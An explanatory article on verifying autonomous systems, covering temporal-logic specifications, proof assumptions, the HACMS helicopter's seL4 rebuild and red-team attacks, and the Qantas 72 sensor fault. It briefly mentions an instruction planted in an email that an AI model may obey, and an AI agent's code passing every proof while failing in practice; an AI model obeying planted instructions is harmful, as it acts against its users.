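# Verifying appropriate behaviour and data integrity in autonomous systems

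## Trustworthiness, security and what a proof can say

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without a person commanding each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, software that can move an airliner's control surfaces without the pilot, and AI agents that run commands on a company's computers. Because nobody approves each action beforehand, the people who build, license or live near such a system need evidence that it behaves appropriately, meaning that its actions fit its purpose, the rules and the situation. They also need evidence that its data are sound, because even a faultless program can fly an aircraft into a hill if the altimeter reads too high.

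Testing supplies some of that evidence, but only for the situations tested. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence, a line that Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues quote in their survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025). Engineers therefore also use mathematical proof, backup systems that take over during operation, and checks for faulty or forged data. Each of these methods works only under certain conditions, and much of the difficulty is finding out what those conditions are and whether they hold.

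### Four ways for a drone to do harm

Suppose a company delivers parcels by drone. The drone gets its position from satellite signals, its height from a barometer, its remaining charge from a battery gauge, and the locations of obstacles from a camera and a stored map.

An attacker could hijack the drone by breaking into its radio link and fly it into a crowd. An attacker could also leave its software alone and transmit counterfeit satellite signals, so that the navigation program works as designed but steers to the wrong street. Data can also be wrong without an attacker. For example, damp in the battery gauge could make it show 30 per cent when 18 per cent remains. The drone can also act inappropriately even when its data is correct and every part works. It might reach the right address, detect a clear patch of lawn with its camera, and descend next to paramedics treating someone there,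 blowing grit over them, because nobody had written a rule about paramedics.

Security is protection against deliberate harm, so it covers the hijacking and the deception. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, also distinguish security by intent, and use "safety" for protection against unintended harm. Trustworthiness is the extent to which evidence justifies relying on a system to do what it should, whatever the source of trouble, so it covers all four cases. Official and industrial definitions are mostly this broad. NIST, the US standards institute, expects a trustworthy information system to keep risk within set levels despite human errors, structural failures and disruptions in its surroundings as well as attacks. The Industrial Internet Consortium's *A Look at Trustworthiness* (2021) lists security as one of five characteristics, alongside safety, privacy, reliability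 and resilience.

*A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 works and finds no agreed list of the characteristics that make up trustworthiness; some schemes had five and one had more than forty. The paper proposes that trustworthiness has two parts, the system's ability to do what people intend it to do and the means people have to assess that ability. The emphasis on assessment seems right, because a drone that has never failed could be dependable and still give the neighbours no good reason to rely on it if nobody may inspect its design and records.

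### Two meanings of data integrity

The deception and the data fault both reach the drone through its data. The usual term here, data integrity, has two meanings. In the narrow sense, data have integrity if nobody has altered them without permission. Three of the four definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *data integrity* cover only this, and the fourth adds accidental change and loss.

In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues for a broader definition of integrity, in which data must be correct from the moment they are collected through every later use and change. On this definition, a system that cannot guarantee such correctness has suffered an integrity breach even if nobody tampered with anything, just as a website that leaves personal data exposed has suffered a privacy breach even if nobody looked.

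The damp gauge shows how much the two meanings differ. Even if the company protected the gauge's reading with the best cryptography available, the flight computer would receive an unaltered but wrong number. An attacker who sends counterfeit satellite signals alters no record inside the drone, and the receiver accurately reports the signals that reach its antenna. Read strictly, the narrow definition therefore does not cover this attack. Schneier counts attacks of this type as integrity violations, and gives the example of small stickers on road signs that fool a driving system. A machine that acts on the physical world also needs data that are complete and current when it uses them. At 20 metres a second, a position that was exact four seconds ago is 80 metres out.

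A longer essay on Schneier's site, *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025), divides the subject into the integrity of inputs, processing, storage and context, the last meaning that information flows only where people would expect it to. Its examples include two failures that involved no attacker. Faulty sensor data led an automated system on the Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly, and a corrupted database file made the US aviation authority halt departures nationwide in 2023. The essay also treats an image generator's biased pictures as an integrity problem, which stretches the term to cover most of what other people call trustworthiness. It is clearer to use "data integrity" only for the data, and "appropriate behaviour" for what the system does with them.

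### Why appropriate behaviour is hard to define

An engineer can define freedom from hijacking fairly exactly: no command without a valid key from the operator changes the drone's flight. The definition refers to a short list of channels and a yes-or-no fact about each message, and it stays the same over any town and in any weather.

No such sentence exists for the paramedics. The company could add a rule about medical emergencies, but it would then need others about funerals, frightened horses and endless other cases. The rules would also conflict, because a drone that must keep away from emergencies cannot bring a defibrillator to one. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describe the same gap in published standards. Standards exist for correct conduct on the road, but when they wrote, ethical standards for the decisions behind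 that conduct were missing or only just emerging. They add that engineers usually assume they can write complete and fixed requirements before a system goes into service, which is a poor assumption for a machine that adapts as it works.

The contrast is one of degree. Schneier points out that AI models cannot distinguish legitimate data from malicious commands, so an attacker can plant an instruction in an ordinary email and an AI assistant may carry it out. Because the email came in through a permitted channel, whether an intrusion took place depends on what the assistant should have done with the text, which is a question about appropriate behaviour.

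### One rule, and the form of a guarantee

What engineers can do is cut pieces out of appropriate behaviour and state those pieces exactly. A precise statement of what a system must or must not do is a specification. Here is one for the drone, in plain words: whenever the drone is flying and its battery is below 30 per cent, it must turn for the depot within 10 seconds. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, the rule becomes:

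> G ( ( flying ∧ battery < 30 ) → F≤10 returning )

"Flying" and "returning" are elementary statements, each true or false at any moment. The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". G (for "globally") means "always", so whatever follows it must be true at every moment of the flight. F means "eventually", at this moment or some later one, and the ≤10 attached to it sets a deadline of ten seconds. Without the deadline, a drone that stayed in the air for another hour before turning back would satisfy the rule.

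Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic for checking computer programs in 1977. According to *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026), that logic constrains the order of events but not the time between them, and metric temporal logic adds time limits. Published rules for drones are similar to the one above. *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System* (2024) contains a stricter battery rule: the charge must stay above 50 per cent throughout the flight, or the drone must return to its launch point.

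A program can check such a formula against the log of a single flight, whereas a proof covers every flight that a model of the drone can produce. Every such proof shows that if assumptions A hold, then property P holds of model M. For example, M might be a simple description of a drone that obeys the battery rule and loses charge as it flies, and P might be that the drone always reaches the depot with charge to spare. The assumptions might be that it takes off fully charged, that the gauge is never more than 2 percentage points out, that flying uses at most 1 point a minute, and that the depot is never more than 20 minutes away. Under these assumptions, the true charge is at least 28 when the gauge falls to 30. The 10 seconds of permitted delay use less than 0.2 of a point and the flight home uses at most 20, so at least 7.8 points remain on landing, which proves P.

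If damp gets into the gauge and makes it show 30 when the true charge is 18, the drone still turns for home on time but falls more than two minutes short of the depot. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't apply to this flight because one of its assumptions was false. The formula's author may also never have noticed that "battery" could mean either the gauge's reading or the true charge. The drone obeyed the rule to the end if it means the reading, but if it means the true charge, the drone broke the rule long before it turned round, and nothing on board could have detected this.

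Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from model to machine as a formula of its own. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical things:

> ( m, x ⊨ Ĝ ) ∧ ( u ⊨ A ) ⇒ ( w, e ⊨ G )

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, a model m, together with material from the design stage such as training data x, satisfies an abstract guarantee Ĝ. On the right, the real system w in its real environment e satisfies the operational guarantee G, which is the one that matters to people under the flight path. The assumptions A connect the two sides, and they concern u, which is m, x, w and e taken together. Li and colleagues accept a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out to be either true or false. "The gauge is within 2 points" qualifies, but "the environment behaves reasonably" does not, because no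 observation would count against it.

### Verification and validation

Even if every assumption is true, the battery rule might be the wrong rule. Perhaps a drone with a failing battery should land in the nearest empty field instead of trying to reach the depot. NASA's *IV&V Overview* distinguishes verification ("Are we building the product right?") from validation ("Are we building the right product?"). Verification checks the product against its stated requirements, while validation checks it against what the mission and the customer need. A proof is a form of verification, so it cannot show that the specification it starts from is the right one.

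This limit has become more important as AI has made proofs easier to produce. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it, with 49,280 proof obligations checked by machine. Human supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than comparable work by hand, though this figure rests on one rough comparison. In one program, the agent swapped two fields in the procedure for making encryption keys. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, but the first encrypted message to an independent program failed.

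*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 500 real programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, resolved 85 per cent of the tasks unaided and 95 per cent when given a correct formal specification. Writing its own specification brought no improvement, and only 56 per cent of those specifications passed the researchers' audit. Those that failed typically specified only part of the required behaviour. The tasks were ordinary software repairs, for which the researchers had a correct solution and a set of tests to compare against. There is no comparable reference for how a drone should behave over a town, so validating a specification there is likely to be harder.

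### Proof, backup and detection

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model or program meets its specification under stated assumptions. In model checking, a program searches the states that a model can reach for one that breaks a required property. In theorem proving, a person or an AI system writes a proof and a program checks each step. Azaiez and colleagues found model checking in 130 of the 181 papers on autonomous robots in their survey and theorem proving in 18, and temporal logic was the most common way to state the property. The great advantage of formal verification is that it can cover cases no tester thought of, which is why engineers put seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked proof, on a helicopter. Model checking becomes harder as the number of states multiplies, and no proof covers everything. For the security software, Philipp's list of what is left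 out includes the compiler, which could mistranslate a proved program into a faulty one, and secrets that leak through the time a calculation takes.

Runtime assurance moves part of the verification from design to operation. A monitor checks the running system against a stated condition and, before the system breaks a limit, hands control to a simpler backup that engineers trust, as when a fighter jet automatically pulls up to avoid hitting the ground. The main controller can then be too complex to prove safe, because safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup. Chance and colleagues report the view that complex systems cannot be fully proved at the design stage and need some checking during operation. Monitoring already works on small vehicles. *SpecGuard* (2024) uses functions in the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots to check temporal-logic rules during a mission, including a minimum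 distance from obstacles. But a monitor that relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller will miss the same emergency. The handover must also happen early enough for the backup to succeed, and calculating how early requires a model with its own assumptions.

Detection means looking for signs that a fault or an attack has affected data or components. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between faults and attacks with a message. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether noise has changed anything. An attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match, so to detect attacks the sender uses a code that depends on a secret key. Both methods reveal changes made between sender and receiver, but not a sensor reading that was wrong from the start. To detect a wrong reading,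 engineers compare it with other sensors or with a model's prediction, and treat a large difference (the residual) as a warning. Detection also needs a safe response, because after a warning the drone is still flying and has a reading it cannot use.

### What researchers assume

All three approaches depend on assumptions, so it matters how well people state them. Li and colleagues examined 104 research papers from 2014 to 2024, with 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption with one or more subjects. About 54 per cent of the labels concerned the model, for instance how it simplifies the real system or how closely it matches that system. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5 per cent.

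That is a small share for a part that the rest of the system depends on. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet papers stated assumptions about perception less often for safety guarantees than for performance claims. Many appear to take accurate sensing for granted without saying so. Assumptions specific to neural networks were also rare, even when the system contained a neural network. Many safety guarantees held only if the system started within a declared range of conditions, as the drone's guarantee holds only if it takes off fully charged. Some papers do better. Li and colleagues single out a safety proof that requires no more than k of any m consecutive measurements to go missing, a condition an engineer can check on a real machine.

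The survey has weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. The assumptions were sorted by hand, and some that were labelled as model simplifications may really have been about sensors. The survey excluded research on the security of these systems, so the near-absence of security guarantees in its sample means little. Its main limitation is that it covers only what researchers publish. A paper may omit an assumption for lack of space, and engineers at a drone company may test their gauges every morning without writing about it. The survey is therefore good evidence that published guarantees seldom come with a testable account of the data they need, but weak evidence about how carefully anyone checks a deployed machine.

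Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state bounds on sensor noise, delay and missing data, and then report how the guarantee changes as those bounds loosen. For example, in the worst case, the drone still reaches the depot with less than 1 point of charge left if its gauge reads 9 points high, but fails to reach it if the gauge reads 10 points high.

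## A helicopter whose software was proved to keep intruders out

Proving the delivery drone's battery guarantee took a few lines of arithmetic, but a working aircraft runs on something like a hundred thousand lines of code, and an intruder may need a mistake in only one of them. In 2012 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether proof could protect software of that size. In *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, Fisher describes how researchers developed each technique on a hobby quadcopter, which everyone in the programme could use, before engineers at Boeing applied it to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, 32 feet long, that can fly itself with or without a pilot aboard.

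The main goal of HACMS was to guarantee that nobody without authority could command the aircraft. That property is about as easy to specify as any in this field, so HACMS is a good test of how much can be proved when the specification is not the main obstacle.

### The first attack

Each aircraft carries two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer exchanges radio messages with the ground station, runs the camera, and passes commands to the flight computer.

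DARPA began by having a red team of professional hackers try to break into the aircraft. The quadcopter did not encrypt its radio messages, so the team could take over the link. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving other suppliers' components. The team could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune.

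An attacker needed only one vulnerability because the mission software had no internal barriers. Anyone who took over the camera code could also reach the navigation code. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report on this part of the programme, gives the software's size as 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux.

### Rebuilding around a small core

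Proving all 87,000 lines correct was not feasible, so HACMS used seL4, the proved operating-system core (or kernel), to contain the unproved code. seL4 controls which program may use which memory and which device. It has about 10,000 lines of C code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the original proof took roughly 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 20 lines of proof for every line of C. At the same rate, proving the helicopter's mission software would have taken more than 170 person-years.

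Klein and colleagues compare the conversion to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in proof, first moved the whole program into a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, running on top of seL4. That step added no security, but it allowed them to separate the navigation code from the camera code. They left the camera code and the data recorder largely unchanged, each in its own Linux virtual machine, and assumed that attackers would find security flaws there. They rewrote the navigation code in Ivory, a programming language that prevents the most common memory errors.

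Boeing also added three parts. One checks that each message comes from an authorised ground station, and another checks that the station is allowed to give that type of order. The third, a geofence, keeps the helicopter inside a rectangle on the map.

### What the kernel proof establishes

The proof of seL4 has several layers. The top layer is an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to any request from a program. Below that are a more detailed specification, the C code, and the machine code that the processor runs, in that order. At each step, a machine-checked proof shows that the lower layer does only what the layer above it allows. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* notes that these proofs also rule out whole classes of programming errors, including the buffer overflows that attackers often exploit.

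A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification let programs interfere with one another. The researchers therefore proved further theorems about the access that seL4 permits. A program can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a token that names the object and the holder's rights over it. An access policy summarises which components have which rights. For example, a policy might let the camera software send messages to the mission manager but give it no other right over the rest of the system.

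The theorem of authority confinement shows that no component ever gains a right that the policy does not list, however long the system runs. The integrity theorem shows that no component can change data unless the policy lets it. In simplified form:

> ( s —c→ s′ ) ∧ ( s(x) ≠ s′(x) ) ⇒ P allows c to change x

Here s is the state of the machine before component c acts, s′ is the state afterwards, x is any piece of data, and P is the policy. If x differs between the two states, P must have allowed c to change it. Under the example policy, the camera software can change only its own data and, by sending a message, the mission manager's message buffer and whether the manager is waiting or running. Without authority confinement, this would give little protection, because the camera software might first acquire a new right and then use it.

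The theorem holds for any c, whatever code c contains. Nobody has to prove the camera software correct, or even read it, and an attacker who replaces all of it faces the same limit. But the theorem covers data integrity only in the narrow sense. It still holds if the navigation unit has permission to write the altitude and writes a figure 100 metres too high.

DARPA's description of the red team as mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in the camera's partition is too strong for the helicopter. When Klein and colleagues wrote, the full chain of proofs, from the security theorems down to machine code, applied to the kernel on one type of Arm processor, but the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel chip. Rockwell Collins reports that the proof for 64-bit Intel chips still contained open assumptions between the detailed specification and the C code, and that an earlier move from Arm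 to Intel had changed about half of the kernel's code. The helicopter's kernel was closely related to a fully proved one, which is good evidence of isolation but not a proof of it.

### Contracts between components

Besides being isolated from each other, components must work together correctly. The team wrote an assume-guarantee contract for each important component of the mission software, stating what must be true of the component's inputs and what will then be true of its outputs.

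The helicopter follows a NATO protocol that gives each ground station a level of authority from 1 to 5. Level 3 covers the camera, level 4 covers navigation, and level 5 includes launch and recovery. In the contracts, the authentication component guarantees that any request it passes on is for a level between 1 and 5, and the level manager, which receives the request next, assumes this.

A tool called AGREE takes the components' guarantees as given and tries to prove that the whole system meets a requirement. If it cannot, it may produce a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the requirement fails. Engineers must show separately, by model checking or testing, that each component's code keeps its contract. One requirement that AGREE proved for the helicopter looks like this in the notation used for the battery rule:

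> G ( ( arrived ∧ 800 ≤ type ≤ 999 ) → level ≥ 4 )

Message types 800 to 999 are for navigation, so the formula means that whenever a navigation command reaches the flight component, the level in force is at least 4.

AGREE found a counterexample to another requirement, that the helicopter could enter a certain manual navigation mode only while the level was 4 or 5. A station at level 4 orders the change of mode, then gives up control while the flight component is still carrying out the order. Giving up control sets the level to 0, so the helicopter enters the mode at level 0. The engineers concluded that the fault was probably in their formula, which checked the level when the mode changed, although they cared about the level when the order arrived.

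The team was unusually frank about its modelling assumptions. One was that no component interrupts another, which the team called "actually false" in its report, since the operating system constantly switches between components. The engineers argued that this did no harm, because each component runs for far less time than the interval between its runs. Another was that a new message overwrites an unread one, whereas the real software queues messages. AGREE had no good way to represent queues, and it produced a counterexample in which one message overwrites another. These assumptions meet Li and colleagues' criterion, since each is definitely true or false, but the team had to justify the difference between the model and the aircraft in prose.

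### One forged command

An attacker with a radio transmitter might try to send the helicopter to a new waypoint. The forged message first reaches the mission computer's network software, which is unverified C code that the attacker may be able to take over. But the network software can only pass packets to the authentication component, which accepts a message only if it decrypts correctly and passes a check that depends on a secret key. The attacker does not have the key, so the component discards the message, and it never reaches the level manager or the flight computer.

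A dishonest operator at a genuine station with level 3 could send a navigation command that passes authentication, but the level manager would not forward it, because navigation commands need at least level 4. The operator could first ask for a higher level. Boeing's code would then check whether the station is on a list of those entitled to that level. The contracts leave out this check, so the proof does not show that it works.

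The attacker could also start from inside, having broken into the camera's virtual machine. That virtual machine has no direct connection to the flight computer and cannot reach the memory that holds the key. Rockwell Collins staged this attack on the quadcopter in April 2017. On an unprotected version, the intruder found the keys in memory, replaced them and landed the aircraft in "hostile territory". On the protected version, the same search showed only blank memory. The intruder then started a program that copied itself until the virtual machine crashed, which disabled the camera. The quadcopter still responded to its ground station, and the operator restarted the camera within seconds.

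An attacker who stole the key of a station with level 4 or 5 would defeat all of these defences, because the forged command would be identical to a genuine one. Cofer and colleagues accept that nothing straightforward can be done about an attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity.

### Tests with full access to the code

The red team returned after each of the programme's three 18-month phases. It had the source code, the design documents and the results of the analysis, and it sat in on design meetings. DARPA gave the team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, and it failed. DARPA then gave the team complete control of the camera's virtual machine, but it could not break out of it. Cofer and colleagues report that the team found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. In its final report, the team judged them resilient against "most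 forms of attack".

This is stronger evidence than most security tests provide, because the attackers did not have to guess how the system worked. It is still the result of one team working for a limited time, and Dijkstra's remark about testing also applies to attacks. The tests were most valuable as a check on the proof's assumptions. A proof cannot show that someone forgot to account for a cable or a maintenance socket, but an attacker studying the design might notice the omission.

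On 9 February 2017, the helicopter flew under cyberattack from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. DARPA says two test pilots were at the controls while the red team tried to hack the aircraft. Rockwell Collins describes a more limited demonstration of two prepared attacks, with a safety pilot on board. Klein and colleagues say the safety pilot never touched the controls.

The first attack came from a tiny computer plugged into the USB socket meant for the data recorder's memory stick. It identified itself as a keyboard and sent commands to fold the camera away. This disabled the camera on the original software, but on the new software the attack could not get out of the data recorder's virtual machine.

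For the second attack, Boeing altered the camera software to imitate sabotage by a supplier. In one of its modes, the helicopter circles the point its camera is aimed at, and the altered software reported a point on a mountain outside the permitted area. Isolation could not prevent this, because the camera software had permission to report where the camera was aimed. The geofence stopped the attack by continually comparing the helicopter's position and speed with the boundary and ordering the helicopter to hold before it could cross.

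A monitor therefore worked in a case that the integrity theorem did not cover. But the geofence checked only a rectangular boundary, so a false point inside it would have sent the helicopter to the wrong place without raising an alarm. The geofence also relied on the helicopter's own estimate of its position, which false satellite signals can corrupt.

### What the proofs took for granted

Klein and colleagues assume strong cryptography with a key that nobody can guess, and they exclude radio jamming because software cannot prevent it. The proofs assume that the hardware works as described, so they do not cover attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. They also do not cover timing channels, through which a program can learn a secret from how long another program takes. Work to close those channels, called "time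 protection", was still in progress in July 2026, when Sison (2026) presented it in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, the proof did not cover the kernel's handwritten assembly code, its startup code, or its management of the processor's caches, all of which people have checked by hand. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system with no such proof. Its innermost control loop, which keeps the aircraft stable, remained in the original C. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

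Most of the trouble came from drivers, the programs that operate individual devices. One driver on the quadcopter failed to clear a signal from its device, so the signal repeated until the aircraft's software broke down. The fault appeared only under heavy load. Finding and fixing it took at least a person-month and ended two weeks before a demonstration. Another driver kept time a third too slowly. To prove a driver correct, an engineer needs an exact description of the device, but Rockwell Collins found that manufacturers seldom supply one and that even their informal data sheets contained errors.

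Faults also arose between parts that were sound on their own. Two code generators used different conventions for passing the current time between functions. No tool detected the mismatch, and the system froze at unpredictable moments. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the argument combining the separate proofs into a claim about the whole aircraft was still informal.

### An authorised user may order anything

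The security requirements started from the premise that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes or destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user might do with a military aircraft, since someone might have a good reason to fly a drone into the sea, such as keeping it out of enemy hands.

The premise also makes the problem manageable, because the software needs only the message, the key and a table of levels to decide whether a command is authorised. Because the operator judges whether the command is wise, the team could state the required property in one line and check it by machine.

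The drawback is that most of what could go wrong with the delivery drone remains possible. A tired operator can enter the wrong coordinates. A correctly authorised order can send the helicopter to land among paramedics. A faulty altimeter can give the operator and the flight computer a reading that wrongly indicates there is room to descend. Every theorem still holds in these cases because the right person gave the order and nobody tampered with the data.

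The geofence shows that the team did not apply the premise strictly. The plan for the 2017 demonstration called for the ground operator to upload a route that crossed the boundary and for the helicopter to reject it, even though the operator was fully authorised. Boeing had thus added one small rule about appropriate behaviour, which it could do because a rectangle is easy to define. A rule against landing near people in distress would have needed a camera system able to detect them and definitions of "near" and "distress", neither of which an isolation proof can provide.

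The premise becomes harder to defend as people hand more decisions to software. In HACMS, a person at a ground station chose the waypoints. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes newer mission software that takes a general goal and some preferences from the operator, then coordinates several drones and steers each one. If the system treats this software as an authorised user, the old guarantee still keeps outsiders from giving orders, but it doesn't limit the software, which now gives most of the orders.

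### Cheaper proofs since 2025

Cofer's presentation comes from PROVERS, DARPA's successor programme. According to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*, the programme lasts 42 months and aims to let ordinary software developers use formal methods without disrupting their work much. By September 2025, one of its teams had run the unmodified drone software in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included the real type of processor board. The software needed several processor cores, which seL4 could not yet fully support, so some of the programs ran elsewhere in the simulation.

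The kernel's proofs also now cover more hardware. In seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), Gerwin Klein reports that the share of Arm platforms with a verified version rose from 13 to 90 per cent in a year. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced in 2026 that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors were complete. A later release, seL4 17.0.0, fixed security problems in unverified versions of the kernel and in code that the proofs of the verified versions do not cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of these problems. Because the faults were outside the proofs' coverage, they support both the proofs and the warnings about their limits.

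The effort needed to write proofs has fallen steeply. In 2012, people finished a formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result in algebra, after six years of work. In the abstract of a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), David Hardin of Collins Aerospace says that AI agents are quickly lowering the barriers to using formal methods.

*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of F*, a programming language designed for proof, dates the change in software to late 2025, when AI agents became able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. That is similar in length to the original proof of seL4, although lines in different proof languages are not strictly comparable. AI agents also wrote and proved Philipp's security software. With agents able to do this work, the 170 person-years of work that ruled out a proof of the helicopter's mission software no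 longer look like a fixed obstacle.

As proofs become easier to produce, much of the difficulty moves to the specification. The Feit–Thompson theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning decades before anyone proved it, but nobody has a comparably short, agreed statement of how a helicopter should behave. Even in HACMS, where the requirements were simple, the rule about manual navigation did not express what its writers meant. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, the company that created Ivory, observes that proving individual theorems is only part of the work, and that much of the rest is choosing definitions and analysing requirements. AI does not yet do that part reliably, as Ma and colleagues found when they audited specifications written by an AI model.

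Quicker and easier proofs can nevertheless help people write better specifications. AGREE's counterexample exposed the bad rule about navigation modes before anyone flew with it, and engineers who can test a new formula in minutes will find more such mistakes than engineers who wait months for each proof. They can also check a specification by proving consequences it ought to have, as the seL4 researchers did when they proved integrity from the kernel's abstract specification. Easier proofs also make it practical to verify parts that HACMS left out, such as the Intel version of the kernel and the lookup of authorised stations.

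It helps less with assumptions about the physical world. An AI agent could prove a driver correct against the manufacturer's data sheet in an afternoon, but if the data sheet is wrong, the driver will still fail, and someone has to measure the device to find out. The same holds for the mission software in PROVERS. Cofer lists a "behavior monitor" among the features planned for later phases. Before it can stop the drones from behaving unsuitably, someone will have to define unsuitable behaviour in terms of quantities the drones can measure.

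## Two airliners that pitched down without a pilot's command

The HACMS proofs kept intruders out of the helicopter but did not protect it against wrong data from its own instruments. Two airliner incidents show how much harm such data can do even without an attack. In 2008 a Qantas jet cruising over the Indian Ocean suddenly pitched nose-down, and in 2025 a JetBlue jet did the same on its way from Mexico to the United States. No pilot had commanded either movement, and investigators have reported no sign of an attack.

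An aircraft can act as an autonomous system even with two pilots in the cockpit. On modern Airbus aircraft, computers sit between the pilots' sidesticks and the control surfaces, and they can move those surfaces on their own. On the Qantas flight, they pushed the nose down for almost two seconds, and the pilots' sidestick inputs had no effect during that time.

### Three sensor units and one number

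Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. Its flight computers relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. To prevent a stall, the computers lower the nose by moving the elevators, hinged surfaces at the tail.

According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), three separate units supplied the computers with the angle of attack, along with speed, altitude and other data. This duplication, called redundancy, lets a system disregard one bad value when the other two are good. For most quantities, the computers used the median, the middle value of the three, so one wildly wrong value had no effect.

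Airbus treated the angle of attack differently because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slid sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2.

A wild value affects an average far more than a median, so Airbus added safeguards. The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a set amount for more than 1 second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. To cover the time before a rejection, as soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, they also held the last good angle for 1.2 seconds. In normal operation, they limited how fast the average could change.

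Airbus considered that the computers could use an old angle for at most 1.2 seconds in a rapid manoeuvre. After that, they had to take a fresh average of sensors 1 and 2. For that one reading, they neither limited the change nor checked whether the two sensors agreed with the third.

### How two spikes got through

The table shows how this went wrong. The angles come from Airbus's reconstruction of the flight, but the exact start and stop times of the spikes are illustrative. Sensors 2 and 3 read 2.3° throughout.

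| Time (seconds) | Sensor 1 | What the computers do | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 2.3° | Average sensors 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 | 50.6° | Detect the spike and hold the last good angle | 2.3° |
| 0.2 | 2.3° | Continue the hold; the spike was too short for a rejection | 2.3° |
| 1.1 | 50.6° | Continue the hold; a new spike does not restart it | 2.3° |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | End the hold and average sensors 1 and 2 unchecked | 26° |
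| 1.6 | 2.3° | Return to the true angle gradually | Falling from 26° |

Either spike alone would have been harmless. The second did damage only because it was present when the hold ended, and the limit on the rate of change then prolonged the error by slowing the return to the correct angle. Averaging 50.6° with a correct reading also happened to keep the angle in use below 30°, above which the computers would have switched off their stall protection.

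The elevators moved 10°, of which 4° came from stall protection and 6° from a mechanism that counters a nose-up tendency at high speed. The aircraft pitched to 8.4° below the horizontal and lost 650 feet, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The ATSB reports that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later, though less violently, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

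The aircraft had three primary flight computers, each with two channels that checked each other's calculations. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, so a slip by one programmer was unlikely to appear in both. But both teams had worked from the same specification, which contained the fault. The channels disagreed briefly because they read the sensors at slightly different moments, and the first computer recorded a fault about two seconds after the pitch-down began. Other computers took over its work, but they were running the same procedure for the angle of attack and caused the second pitch-down.

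### An altitude labelled as an angle

Sensor 1 was working properly. The spikes came from the unit that processed its readings, and their size suggests that they were altitude values read as angles. The unit sent each value as a row of binary digits, or bits, with a label to identify the quantity. In an altitude message, two of the bits stand for 32,768 feet and 4,096 feet. In an angle-of-attack message, the same two bits stand for 45° and 5.625°. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, which is 32,768 plus 4,096 plus a small remainder. A computer that read those two bits as an angle would get 50.625°, exactly the value on the flight recorder.

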